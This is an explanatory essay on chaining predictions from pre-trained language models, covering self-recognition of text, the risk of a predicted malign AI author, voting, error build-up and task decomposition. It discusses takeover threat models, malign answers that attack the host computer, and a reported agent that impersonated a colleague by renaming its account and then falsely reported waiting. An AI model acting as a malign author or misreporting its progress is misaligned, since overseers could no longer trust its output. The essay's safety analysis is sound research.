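Models trained as assistants respond differently to their own text than to other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain a model is about each next word as it reads. Five assistant models answered the same 20 questions, and each then read all the answers. Each was most certain when reading its own answers, even though all the answers sounded much alike. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and largest in those with about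 70 billion. Overall, assistant models were three to four times less uncertain on their own text than on other text.

Purely pre-trained models, which are the natural choice for a chain, showed almost none of this. G. and Lindsey examined one 32-billion-parameter model at several stages of its training. Before assistant training, it treated its own text much like anyone else's. It began to treat its own text differently as soon as that training started, at first only when the text appeared in the assistant's part of a conversation, and later wherever it appeared. The pre-trained version of another model did react to how its text was sampled. Its uncertainty stayed level when words were drawn in proportion to their probabilities, but fell steadily when the sampling favoured likelier words. Many people use the latter setting to get tidier output, but a user who wants a chain to keep reading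 like human work has some reason to avoid it.

Studies that ask models whether they wrote a text have had mixed results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models almost never said yes, and when they had to name which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work with similarly mixed findings. One group found that models had some ability to tell their own text from other people's, another found that models just picked whichever answer they thought best, and a third found that the result depended on the model. According to a review in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), a small assistant model succeeded across several tasks on which its pre-trained version did badly.

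*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also reports that a model can check text against its own earlier intentions. In a chain, each call starts afresh, so it has no earlier intentions to check the text against and would have to rely on the text alone. *AwarenessBench* (2026) is designed to measure this ability. In its test, a model continues a passage from its first 128 characters and later has to tell its own continuation from the original human one.

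An assistant model may be especially likely to mistake a predicted professional's text for its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, the assistant claimed as its own 89% of the summaries it had written while playing a librarian but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate, and a transport planner presumably sounds more like the librarian. The assistant also confidently claimed summaries written by the pre-trained version of the model.

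These results show that some models detect AI-written input and continue it differently. They don't show that a model infers that the author is an AI and then writes as that AI. A model can predict its next word with more confidence and still write exactly what a planner would. The German study described earlier suggests that even pre-trained models contain information about whether an AI wrote a text, though their stated answers mostly didn't reflect it.

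No experiment has tested the full mechanism. A suitable one would run long chains with a pre-trained model, present the same notes in different ways, for example as a morning's work or a month's, and replace some of them with real human notes. It would measure whether later steps become less like a person's work and more like an AI's. The experiment would be cheap to run with present-day models. It would give a value for *r*, which is currently a guess, but it could not show how a far more capable predictor would behave.

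### Many separate runs

Hubinger and colleagues prefer to divide a problem among runs that never see each other's output. Each prompt is then fairly likely by itself, and the improbabilities don't multiply. Suppose a project has ten parts, each with a 1 in 10 chance of existing naturally, and the prior probability of a hidden AI is 0.0001. If a single prompt presents all ten parts as complete, the chance of a human explanation is about one in a million. With ten separate prompts, there is about a 99% chance that the model never predicts an AI author.

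The comparison reverses when the parts are ordinary. If each has a 99% chance of existing naturally, one combined prompt carries a risk of about 0.01%, while ten separate prompts carry about 0.1% in total, because the prior chance of an AI author applies to each prompt. Using formulas that treat the runs as independent, james.lucassen and evhub also conclude that separate runs are better for unlikely requests and combined runs for likelier ones. Hubinger and colleagues' advice is therefore right for ambitious research but could be wrong for a chain of ordinary steps.

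Separate runs also can't build on one another. *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* distinguishes broad problems, which split into many parts that people can work on at once, from deep ones, which need long sequences of thought. According to the paper, separate runs should do well on broad problems and struggle with deep ones. The paper does allow the user to write a new question after reading an answer, and treats this as posing no danger of self-fulfilling predictions. In the car tree, seven of the eleven questions can be answered independently. The other four combine earlier answers, and the family could do most of that with a calculator. A long proof in which every lemma depends on the previous one can't be split into independent questions whose answers are this easy to combine.

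The earlier warning about many runs still applies: independent risks add up, while shared ones don't. At a risk of 0.001 a run, the chance of at least one malign author in 1,000 independent runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the risk is fully correlated, the chance stays at 0.001. The actual chance could lie in between. james.lucassen and evhub expect a lot of correlation, but add that a hidden AI could reduce it by staying off the internet. The predictor's estimate of whether the AI exists would then be less certain, so its runs would differ more, and the user's total risk would rise even though the average risk per run stayed the same.

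For a question with a short answer, such as a price, the user can run the step three times and keep whatever answer at least two runs give. The table assumes that malign answers agree with each other.

| How a risk of 0.001 per run arises | Any malign author in 1,000 runs | Any malign answer winning a vote, over 1,000 questions with three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Each run is an independent draw | 63% | 0.3% |
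| A 10% chance that every run carries a 1% risk, otherwise no risk | 10% | 2.6% |
| All runs are malign or none is | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Voting helps a lot in the first row and not at all in the last. It also triples the number of runs, so in the first row the chance that at least one run writes a malign answer rises from 63% to 95%. That makes voting counterproductive if a single malign answer can do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an answer that attacks the computer it is running on. Voting on the price of insurance seems safe enough. Voting is less useful for plans and arguments, because two honest runs will rarely produce the same one.

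The runs in a chain are not independent. If one step has an AI author, the next step is predicted from that author's notes, which can make the same voice more likely. An early vote is therefore worth more than a late one, because it can keep the bad notes from being passed on.

### Making the notes believable

One simple remedy is to label the notes with their true source. A heading such as "Draft figures from a language model, for the planner to check" explains why they appeared so quickly and leaves a clear place for a person to take over. The user needs only the *next* words to be human, and people now often comment on AI drafts. However, the label is evidence that capable AI exists in the prompt's world, a drawback that also arises with predicted people who suspect a simulation. This probably matters little in a present-day setting, where the predictions would reflect capable AI anyway,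 but it would spoil a prompt set in 1995.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a world whose developers build AI by a method the user considers fairly safe, which could serve as a backstop to such a label. If the predictor still predicts an AI author, that author is then more likely to be benign. But the method has to be believable, because if the predictor treats it as certain to fail, the description makes mistakes or manipulation more likely.

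Plausible dates address the cause of the problem more directly. The user can date each step after the one it builds on, instead of claiming that all the notes exist this morning. One planner could not do the 2,500 hours of work in the tree of 10,101 people overnight, but a team of fifty could do it in just over a week. Dating the steps this way can make some of the predictor's "year of research" believable without changing its content. This looks like the best remedy for ordinary projects, though it is untested.

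In longer projects, new AI may appear before the work is finished. Another commenter under johnswentworth's essay proposes a "groundhog day", in which the researcher wakes up repeatedly on the same date, with no memory of earlier rounds but a written record of all the work so far. Because the date never advances, no new AI has time to arise in the predicted world. The commenter concedes that an AI might take over during the repeated day itself, and suggests occasionally checking with the real researcher that the predictions are still on track. But the written record is the kind of evidence Hubinger and colleagues worry about, unless the predictor accepts the loop as the explanation for it.

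Setting the whole chain in the past takes more than changing the date. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model which knows what really happened may treat an invented past as fiction, or as the work of a deceptive AI. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) raises a more mundane worry that present-day models will carry modern knowledge and assumptions into historical settings however carefully someone prompts them. In a chain, one such slip stays in the notes permanently. If a planner in 1995 mentions smartphones, the model has reason to doubt the date at every later step.

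People can also rewrite the sub-answers before passing them on. This removes the machine's style, and if the writer has checked the contents, the next prompt can honestly present them as a colleague's work. Rewriting a figure like £2,700 takes a minute, but having a person at every handoff gives up much of the human time the chain was supposed to save, and rewording doesn't fix a bad idea. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar objection to removing AI-written text from training data: a malign superintelligence could get people to write what it wants. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* also describes detecting AI text as a difficult problem in itself, and if some of that text stays in the training data, the model can no longer learn that the authors are always human.

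### Models that have never read an AI

The alternative to cleaning is to train only on text from before AI writing was common. Hubinger and colleagues considered this as a way to lower the floor, since the relevant prior becomes the probability that a superintelligent AI existed at that time. They worried that it would leave too little data for a competitive model. Several groups have now built such models, mostly for historical research or for testing financial forecasts. Evans calls them "vintage" models in *Vintage Large Language Models* and describes a 2019 cutoff as the easier case. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which covers Polish up to 1918, states that their main advantage is having no later knowledge to suppress.

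A recent cutoff may be enough. When Epoch AI chose human texts for a test of AI detectors, it considered older samples highly unlikely to include a language model's work, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of the same size on about the same amount of text, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. On standard tests, the assistant version of the 2013 model averaged 39.4 and the 2024 version 41.8, so the early cutoff by itself lowered scores only slightly. But these models have only 1.3 billion parameters, and none could do a transport planner's job. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar series reaching back to 1999 and acknowledges that a cutoff necessarily keeps performance below that of current models.

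Earlier training cutoffs reduce a model's capability more. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77.4%. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931 with a counterpart trained on the modern web. The older model did worse on average, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

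Keeping later material out is difficult. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because its training text includes modern introductions, footnotes and wrongly dated documents. Levine and colleagues also used present-day Claude models to judge its answers and practise conversation with it, and a smaller version produced numbered lists after this training. Such training would defeat the purpose of using the model in a chain, because the model would have learned from an AI. Luo and colleagues avoid most of the problem by allowing an answer only if its words come from a historical document, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A chain could also use the pre-trained version, which has had no training with Claude.

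With a past-only model, an AI author is a poor explanation for a year's work appearing overnight, but so is research actually done in one night. A reader in 1913 who found such work on the desk one morning might conclude that it was a hoax or a novel. Continuing a hoax or a novel is unlikely to lead to a takeover of the world, but it would make the next step useless. Questions about the present also make the document less believable. To price this year's car insurance, the user would have to supply current figures, each of which would be further evidence that the document does not come from 1913.

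## How do ordinary mistakes build up, and what corrects them?

Even if every step in a chain has a well-meaning human author, the chain can reach a wrong answer, because people make mistakes and a good predictor copies them. Rare mistakes add up over many steps, just as independent risks of a malign author do. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, each depends on the one before, and nobody corrects anything, 1,000 steps are all right only about 37% of the time. For the tree of 10,101 steps, the chance is about 1 in 24,500. The same arithmetic means that an improvement in accuracy too small to notice on an ordinary test can make the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls to *s* as ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that each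 step is right. For an even chance of a perfect record, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

This calculation overstates the risk of failure for tasks that tolerate errors. A £50 mistake in the car insurance changes the family's saving from £1,450 to £1,400 or £1,500, and the decision stays the same. But a single false lemma can invalidate a long proof. The calculation understates the risk if one mistake makes the next more likely.

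### Combining copies that usually work

In iterated amplification, mistakes can build up in every round. Suppose an assisted person consults ten copies of a model, each copy fails 1% of the time, and one bad reply is enough to spoil the person's answer. Nearly 10% of the answers will then be bad. If a new model imitates those answers and a person consults ten copies of it, 63% will be bad. In 2016 Christiano proposed adding a corrective stage, which he called reliability amplification.

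In his scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each then marks the proposals it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more of the three fail together only about 0.03% of the time, but exactly one fails about 3% of the time. In those cases, picking a proposal at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, which brings the overall failure rate back to about 1%. The scheme therefore helps only if the two good copies can recognise good answers better than chance. If the bad proposal is chosen in only one in thirty of those cases, the overall failure rate falls to about 0.13%.

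A simple majority vote needs no such judgement, but it works only when good answers match. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. Three copies will almost never agree, and if the good copies can't tell which other answers are good, no scheme can get the failure rate below 1%.

Tasks with several stages are harder still, because each copy may have its own plan. Once the group takes the first action from one copy's plan, the other two can't take over if that copy later fails, so the copies have to agree on a shared plan. This is easier in a chain of predicted steps, where each call starts from the notes and has no private plan, but someone must have written the plan in the notes.

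The scheme also assumes that the copies are about equally able. A malicious copy much cleverer than the other two could win the discussion. Arguing also takes time away from the question, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable. Christiano hoped that alternating this stage with ordinary amplification would improve both reliability and capability, which he thought plausible but uncertain.

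At best, consulting ten copies multiplies a small failure rate *ε* by ten, and the three-way vote then reduces it to about 3 × (10*ε*)², or 300*ε*². This lowers the failure rate only if *ε* starts below about 1 in 300. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would improve to 0.03%, while one that fails 1% of the time would worsen to about 2.6%.

A commenter objected that the scheme makes errors more likely on questions that most copies get wrong. If each of three copies independently gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority gives it 65% of the time. At 80%, the majority gives it 90% of the time. Christiano's definitions exclude this case, because the 1% is the chance of drawing a bad copy, and a good copy is safe on every question. He treated questions that nearly every copy fails on as a separate problem, security amplification.

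A chain can have both random and systematic failures. Each call may predict a different author, so if one call happens to predict a careless planner, voting across several calls can remove the mistake. But if hardly any planners have heard of a particular tax, most calls will leave it out, and voting makes the omission more likely.

### A million moves without an error

The most striking success of voting is on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

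Each call to the model asked for one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the reply had to give the next move and the resulting position in a fixed format. The program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the calls for the next move. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and completed the puzzle without an error.

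To see why a lead works so well, suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer *k* ahead contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives an equally long sequence in which the rival wins. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore *p*ᵏ to (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and it wins with probability

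1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

At *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, about one decision in a million goes wrong. That is not quite good enough for a million moves, and gives about a one-in-three chance of a perfect run. With *k* = 4, the chance is about 99%. The formulas that Meyerson and colleagues derive give the following requirements for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed (*k*) | Expected calls |
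|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 220 million |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs little more voting per step. Making each step larger raises the cost because long answers rarely match in full. At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

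In the experiment, the model was wrong about once in a thousand replies of normal length. Meyerson and colleagues chose it by comparing what the whole run would be expected to cost with each model, including the extra votes that a less accurate model would need. Its expected cost was thousands of dollars lower than that of the other proprietary models they considered, although one of those cost less per word and another made fewer errors.

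The program also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. Beyond about 700 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), the error rate rose to around 10%, often because the model had made an early mistake and was reasoning in circles. Such replies were too rare to affect average accuracy much, but they tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were spread evenly, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. This happened on many more moves when the program accepted long replies and repaired bad formatting, and discarding such replies reduced the number.

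Move 10,241 still needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in some replies the model misread one list in the opposite order and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Two of these replies gave the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently. Because the program required an exact match, it counted them as separate answers, which split the wrong vote. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more votes.

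The puzzle is far easier to divide and check than most work people would want a chain to do. The strategy in the prompt reduces each step to a rule: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise unless it was the last disk moved, in which case make the only legal move with another disk. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, calls this carrying out a known plan and names planning as the next step. Every move also has exactly one right answer in one right format. The price of car insurance is nearly as easy to check. For plans and arguments, Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model judge whether two answers are equivalent, which reintroduces the kind of judgement that Christiano's scheme depends on.

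The calls were not predictions of people, either. Meyerson and colleagues recommend giving models tiny, machine-like roles rather than human-sized jobs. Their result shows that voting can keep a very long computation reliable, but it is not evidence that a predicted professional's work can be made equally reliable.

### Votes that share the same mistake

Repeated calls with the same prompt are independent in the sense that each is a fresh draw, but all the draws come from the same distribution. With enough votes, the winner is the answer the model gives most often. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) compares this to a "crowd within", one person's repeated guesses at the same question, which tend to resemble each other more than different people's guesses do.

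Suppose a planner forgets the cost of parking one time in five. Asking repeatedly until one answer leads by three votes would include parking 98.5% of the time. This is a simple way to get the work the planner does on a good day without describing exceptional work in the prompt. But if the planner remembers a particular tax only two times in five, the same vote would include it just 23% of the time, compared with 40% from asking once. HCH has this weakness too, because a thousand copies of Hugh, however faithful, share his blind spots.

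Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 openly available models in groups of up to 30 samples. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right 54.4% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single sample. The first answers were poor because the models had been asked to answer before reasoning, and accuracy rose sharply when they could revise. It rose just as much when they read one other sample as when they read 29.

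Rough numerical estimates, such as the size of a population, benefited even less. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that all of a model's samples shared, so averaging 30 guesses barely helped. A standard formula expresses the loss. If *ρ* measures how strongly two samples tend to be right or wrong on the same questions, then *N* votes are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At *ρ* = 0.5, thirty votes are worth fewer than two.

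A higher average can also hide harm to individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised one model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the other's from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Even where the second model's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time. These questions were far too hard for the models, whereas the steps in a chain are supposed to be easier. In the Hanoi puzzle, the right move was the most common answer at every step, but a user of a chain can't assume that, especially at steps where no one knows the answer.

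Using several different models is a limited safeguard because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models tended to share more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the figure at 87% for its questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but counting votes couldn't reliably identify which.

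A chain can instead use predictions of different people. An accountant is more likely than a transport planner to remember the tax. Meyerson and colleagues similarly suggest rewording prompts to reduce shared errors. Varying the person can only bring out knowledge that the predictor already has.

### Reading a record full of errors

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by the end of 15 turns.

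To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The score counted only whether the model added the new number correctly, so inheriting a wrong total does not by itself explain the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate when given a long, correct record, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

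We would expect this from a predictor. A page of bad arithmetic suggests a careless author, so the predictor is likely to continue it with more bad arithmetic. This is similar to inferring that the author is an AI, but it is milder and can happen without suspicious dates or superhuman work in the text.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The training may shift a model away from continuing the text in the most likely way and toward getting the answer right. If so, the fix is to use something less like a predictor, which removes the reason for building the chain. Alternatively, these models may do better because they work out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

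A chain could copy the second feature by passing on only what the next step needs. When Sinha and colleagues showed one ordinary model only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This worked because the last total contained everything that mattered, as the current position does in the Hanoi puzzle. A planner pricing the bus needs only the number of days, but someone writing a report's conclusion may need nearly the whole report. Other remedies helped less. Voting helped only marginally, and telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results because some made new errors while checking.

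*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 2,518 runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. For general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap must come from hard tasks, where errors cluster whatever the agent has read. The experiment with rewritten records is better evidence that reading past errors causes new ones.

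### Checks from outside

The agents in these runs rarely found their own mistakes. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still completed the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but succeeded only 19% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the lack of such detailed feedback. Asking another model to look for the mistake is not a reliable substitute for that feedback. None of six leading models found the first mistake in more than a third of the long runs. A small model trained to find it did better, and using that model to choose among several attempts raised success on one set of tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

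The evidence needed to correct an error is often already available. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

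For a chain, this favours checks that don't depend on another prediction of the same person. A program can do the additions in the car tree, an insurer can quote the premium, and a timetable gives the length of the bus journey. Where no such check is available, a separate reviewer who sees the original evidence is more likely to catch a mistake than one who reads only the conclusion.

Starting again from clean notes helps with only some errors. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to the point just before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Likewise, a new run of a chain will probably remove an arithmetic slip, but if the user's list of sub-questions leaves out the cost of parking, every new run will leave it out.

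## Who should choose the decomposition, the predicted person or a fixed program?

In HCH, the person at each step writes the sub-questions and can wait for one answer before deciding what to ask next. A tree of predicted steps can copy this by having the predictor write the sub-questions the person would ask. Alternatively, developers can write a fixed program that sets the sequence of calls beforehand, so the model only fills in answers.

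### One question, two designs

Suppose a city council wants to know whether free buses would reduce car traffic. A developer might write a fixed program with four kinds of call. The first decides whether a paper is about free fares. The second and third extract the size of the city and the change in car journeys from each relevant paper. Ordinary code then averages the changes for cities of similar size, and the fourth call writes up the result.

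A predicted transport planner might begin the same way. But if the papers report that most of the new passengers used to walk, the planner can ask why drivers stayed in their cars. If the reason was that buses were too infrequent, the planner can then ask what it would cost to run more of them. The fixed program never reaches these questions, because its developer didn't think to ask who the new passengers were.

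The same freedom lets a bad step do more damage. If forty papers each report a 4% fall in traffic and one call misreads its paper as reporting 40%, the average rises only to 4.9%. But if the planner wrongly decides at the first step that fuel prices matter and fares don't, every later question will be about fuel.

| | The predicted person chooses | Developers write a fixed program |
|---|---|---|
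| Range of tasks | Any question this person could break down | Questions whose structure the developers foresaw |
| What people can inspect | The questions and answers, as they appear | The whole plan in advance, and the answers as they appear |
| What a bad step can do | Give a wrong answer and redirect the investigation | Give a wrong answer that later steps read |
| Whose planning matters | The person's, as well as the model can predict it | The developers' |

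A fixed program doesn't make a malign answer harmless, but developers can limit the damage by requiring a single number from most steps.

### People divide work for people

A predicted planner would divide the work to suit human colleagues. That is right for HCH, where Hugh's questions go to other Hughs. In iterated amplification, a live expert can notice what the current model does badly and ask it for something else. In a chain, a language model does the work that the planner expects people to do.

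Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. Reasoning in steps gives a model more computation, but someone has to decide how to use it. A human plan may give the model tasks it does badly and leave out those it does best. For example, a planner might ask a colleague to look at a map and say where two bus routes overlap, which a text-only model may find hard. The planner wouldn't ask anyone to read 400 letters from residents before lunch, though separate calls to the model could do it in minutes.

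People and models tend to fail on different questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which to trust would have been right 78% of the time.

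That makes a mismatch plausible, but it doesn't show that the wrong division of work does any harm. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*. In their set-up, one model proposes an intermediate result and a second writes the code that should produce it. One task is to turn the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4. The reference solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them, so the first result should be 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A model trained only to copy reference steps proposed 7, 0, 2, 3, −1. Three of the five numbers are right, but no single operation can produce the list, because it would have to turn one 1 into 0 and the other into −1.

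Zenkner and colleagues then also rewarded the first model for proposing steps from which the second could write the right code. The first model matched the reference steps less often, but the pair solved more tasks. They even solved some that the second model failed when given the reference steps, and fewer than 2% of those solutions matched the reference program. The first model still needed training to copy the reference steps. Without it, the model learned to propose meaningless steps, and the pair solved fewer than 20% of test tasks. The reference steps came from short programs and not from people's plans, so the experiment doesn't measure how badly a planner's divisions would suit a predictor. It does show that a model can fail with a logical division of a task and succeed with a different one.

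Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies, both of which bring AI into the predicted world. The first is to predict a person whose strengths resemble the model's. But someone who can summarise forty papers in a minute and can't follow a bus timetable sounds more like a language model than a human planner. If that description fits half of AI authors and one in 100,000 human authors, then with the earlier illustrative prior of 0.0001 for an AI author, the probability that the author is an AI rises to about 83%.

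The other remedy is to tell the planner that an AI will do the work and ask for a plan that suits it. Hubinger and colleagues think this might be less harmful because the planner can remain human. But, like labelling notes as an AI's draft, it gives the planner evidence of AI in their world.

A fixed program can avoid this problem because its developers know that a language model will do the work, and they can plan for it without telling anyone in the predicted world. They can give each of the 400 letters to a separate predicted clerk, who sees only that letter and one ordinary question. Each request still has to be plausible as work for a person. If one clerk had to compare every letter with every other, that would take 79,800 comparisons, and few people would believe that a colleague had done them by hand.

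### What fixed programs can do

Early work with language models relied on fixed programs because the models were poor planners. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a general scheme with two operations. "Decompose" asks for answers to simpler tasks, and "Respond" uses those answers to do the original task. A report on climate policy would need both, since someone has to decide which policies to look into. For books, ordinary code could handle the first operation by cutting the text into pieces. A version of GPT-3 summarised each piece, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until one remained.

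Summarizing books in parts worked on novels of hundreds of thousands of words, far more than the model could read at once, and readers could trace details back to the original passages. About 5% of the summaries were as good as the human-written ones. Many others left out important events or missed the wider context. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir, one model introduces a woman named Laura who has advanced breast cancer and never explains her connection to him. This could happen because each call reads only one part of the book. A person in charge of the whole summary could have asked whether Laura was important enough to include.

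Ought extended the approach from books to research questions. Its *Factored Cognition Primer* (2022) shows developers how to write programs for answering questions recursively, holding debates between models, searching for information and checking answers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved such programs by hand. In one case, the program had to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version found the most relevant section of the paper and asked the model about it. When an answer was wrong, a developer checked the record of calls to see whether the program had picked the wrong section or the model had answered incorrectly from the right one. The developer could then split the faulty step into smaller ones, for instance by having the program list the paper's experiments and ask the model about each in turn.

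On papers held back for testing, this raised accuracy from 25% to 65% on questions about placebos, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing research. The gains depended on having right answers to compare with during development, which a council asking about free buses does not have.

Good sub-questions also don't guarantee a good conclusion. Reppert and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when models answered every part of a compound question correctly, they still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. A fixed program can use ordinary code for the last step if it is arithmetic, but weighing traffic against the cost of extra buses takes judgement, whether the predicted person or the program chose the sub-questions.

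### When the model makes the plan

Newer models can write their own plans. *Recursive Language Models* tested this on long problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 worked on them in three ways: by itself, by writing code that divided the problem and called the model on the parts, and by writing such code with hints on how to divide the problem.

| Problems solved | By itself | Own division | Own division with hints |
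|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

The hints helped in every subject, and without them the model's own plans made results much worse in mathematics and computer science. Running code probably explains part of the gain in chess and logic, but code was available with and without hints, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the advice on planning.

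The model's first division of a task also affected its final score, although it often recovered from a bad start. On a task that required comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5's score rose from 58 to 76 when the system allowed three levels of calls instead of one. With the same change, the score of Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, fell from 48 to 32 on a related task. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that didn't run, and letting its sub-calls write code too gave it more chances to fail.

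*Think, But Don't Overthink* found that dividing the work could hurt a model that didn't need the help. On questions about a long list, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the list directly, 60% with one level of calls and 55% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to benefit, rising from 0% to 42.1% with one level, although in an early run that scored zero it had found the answers but not given them in the required format. These tests used only 20 questions each. In one run with two levels, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, as if it had never seen the text.

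*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares such freely written plans with a fixed set of operations for cutting up a text, filtering the pieces and combining the answers. Across nine models and four tasks, the fixed operations won 29 of 36 comparisons. They won all 12 for the smallest models, but only six of 12 for the strongest. They raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 13.8% to 35.7%, but that of a 405-billion-parameter model only from 55.3% to 57.9%. On questions about computer code, the larger model did better with its own plans (62.1% against 55.7%) because it could reread files and retrace its steps in ways the fixed operations didn't allow.

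Fixed operations also make the cost predictable. If the program cuts a text into *k* pieces at each of *d* levels, and ordinary code combines the answers, it makes

*k*ᵈ + 1

calls, one for each of the smallest pieces and one to identify the type of task. With two pieces and three levels, that is nine. The program must stop because each piece is shorter than the text it came from, which is the same argument from ranks that gives HCH a unique answer.

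All these models are trained policies, and no one has run the comparison with predicted people. A predictor may have learned how planners divide problems and still divide a new one badly. The results suggest that a fixed program helps more when the predictor is weaker at planning, and that for strong planners the choice depends on the task. The strongest models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so a current model may benefit less from a fixed program.

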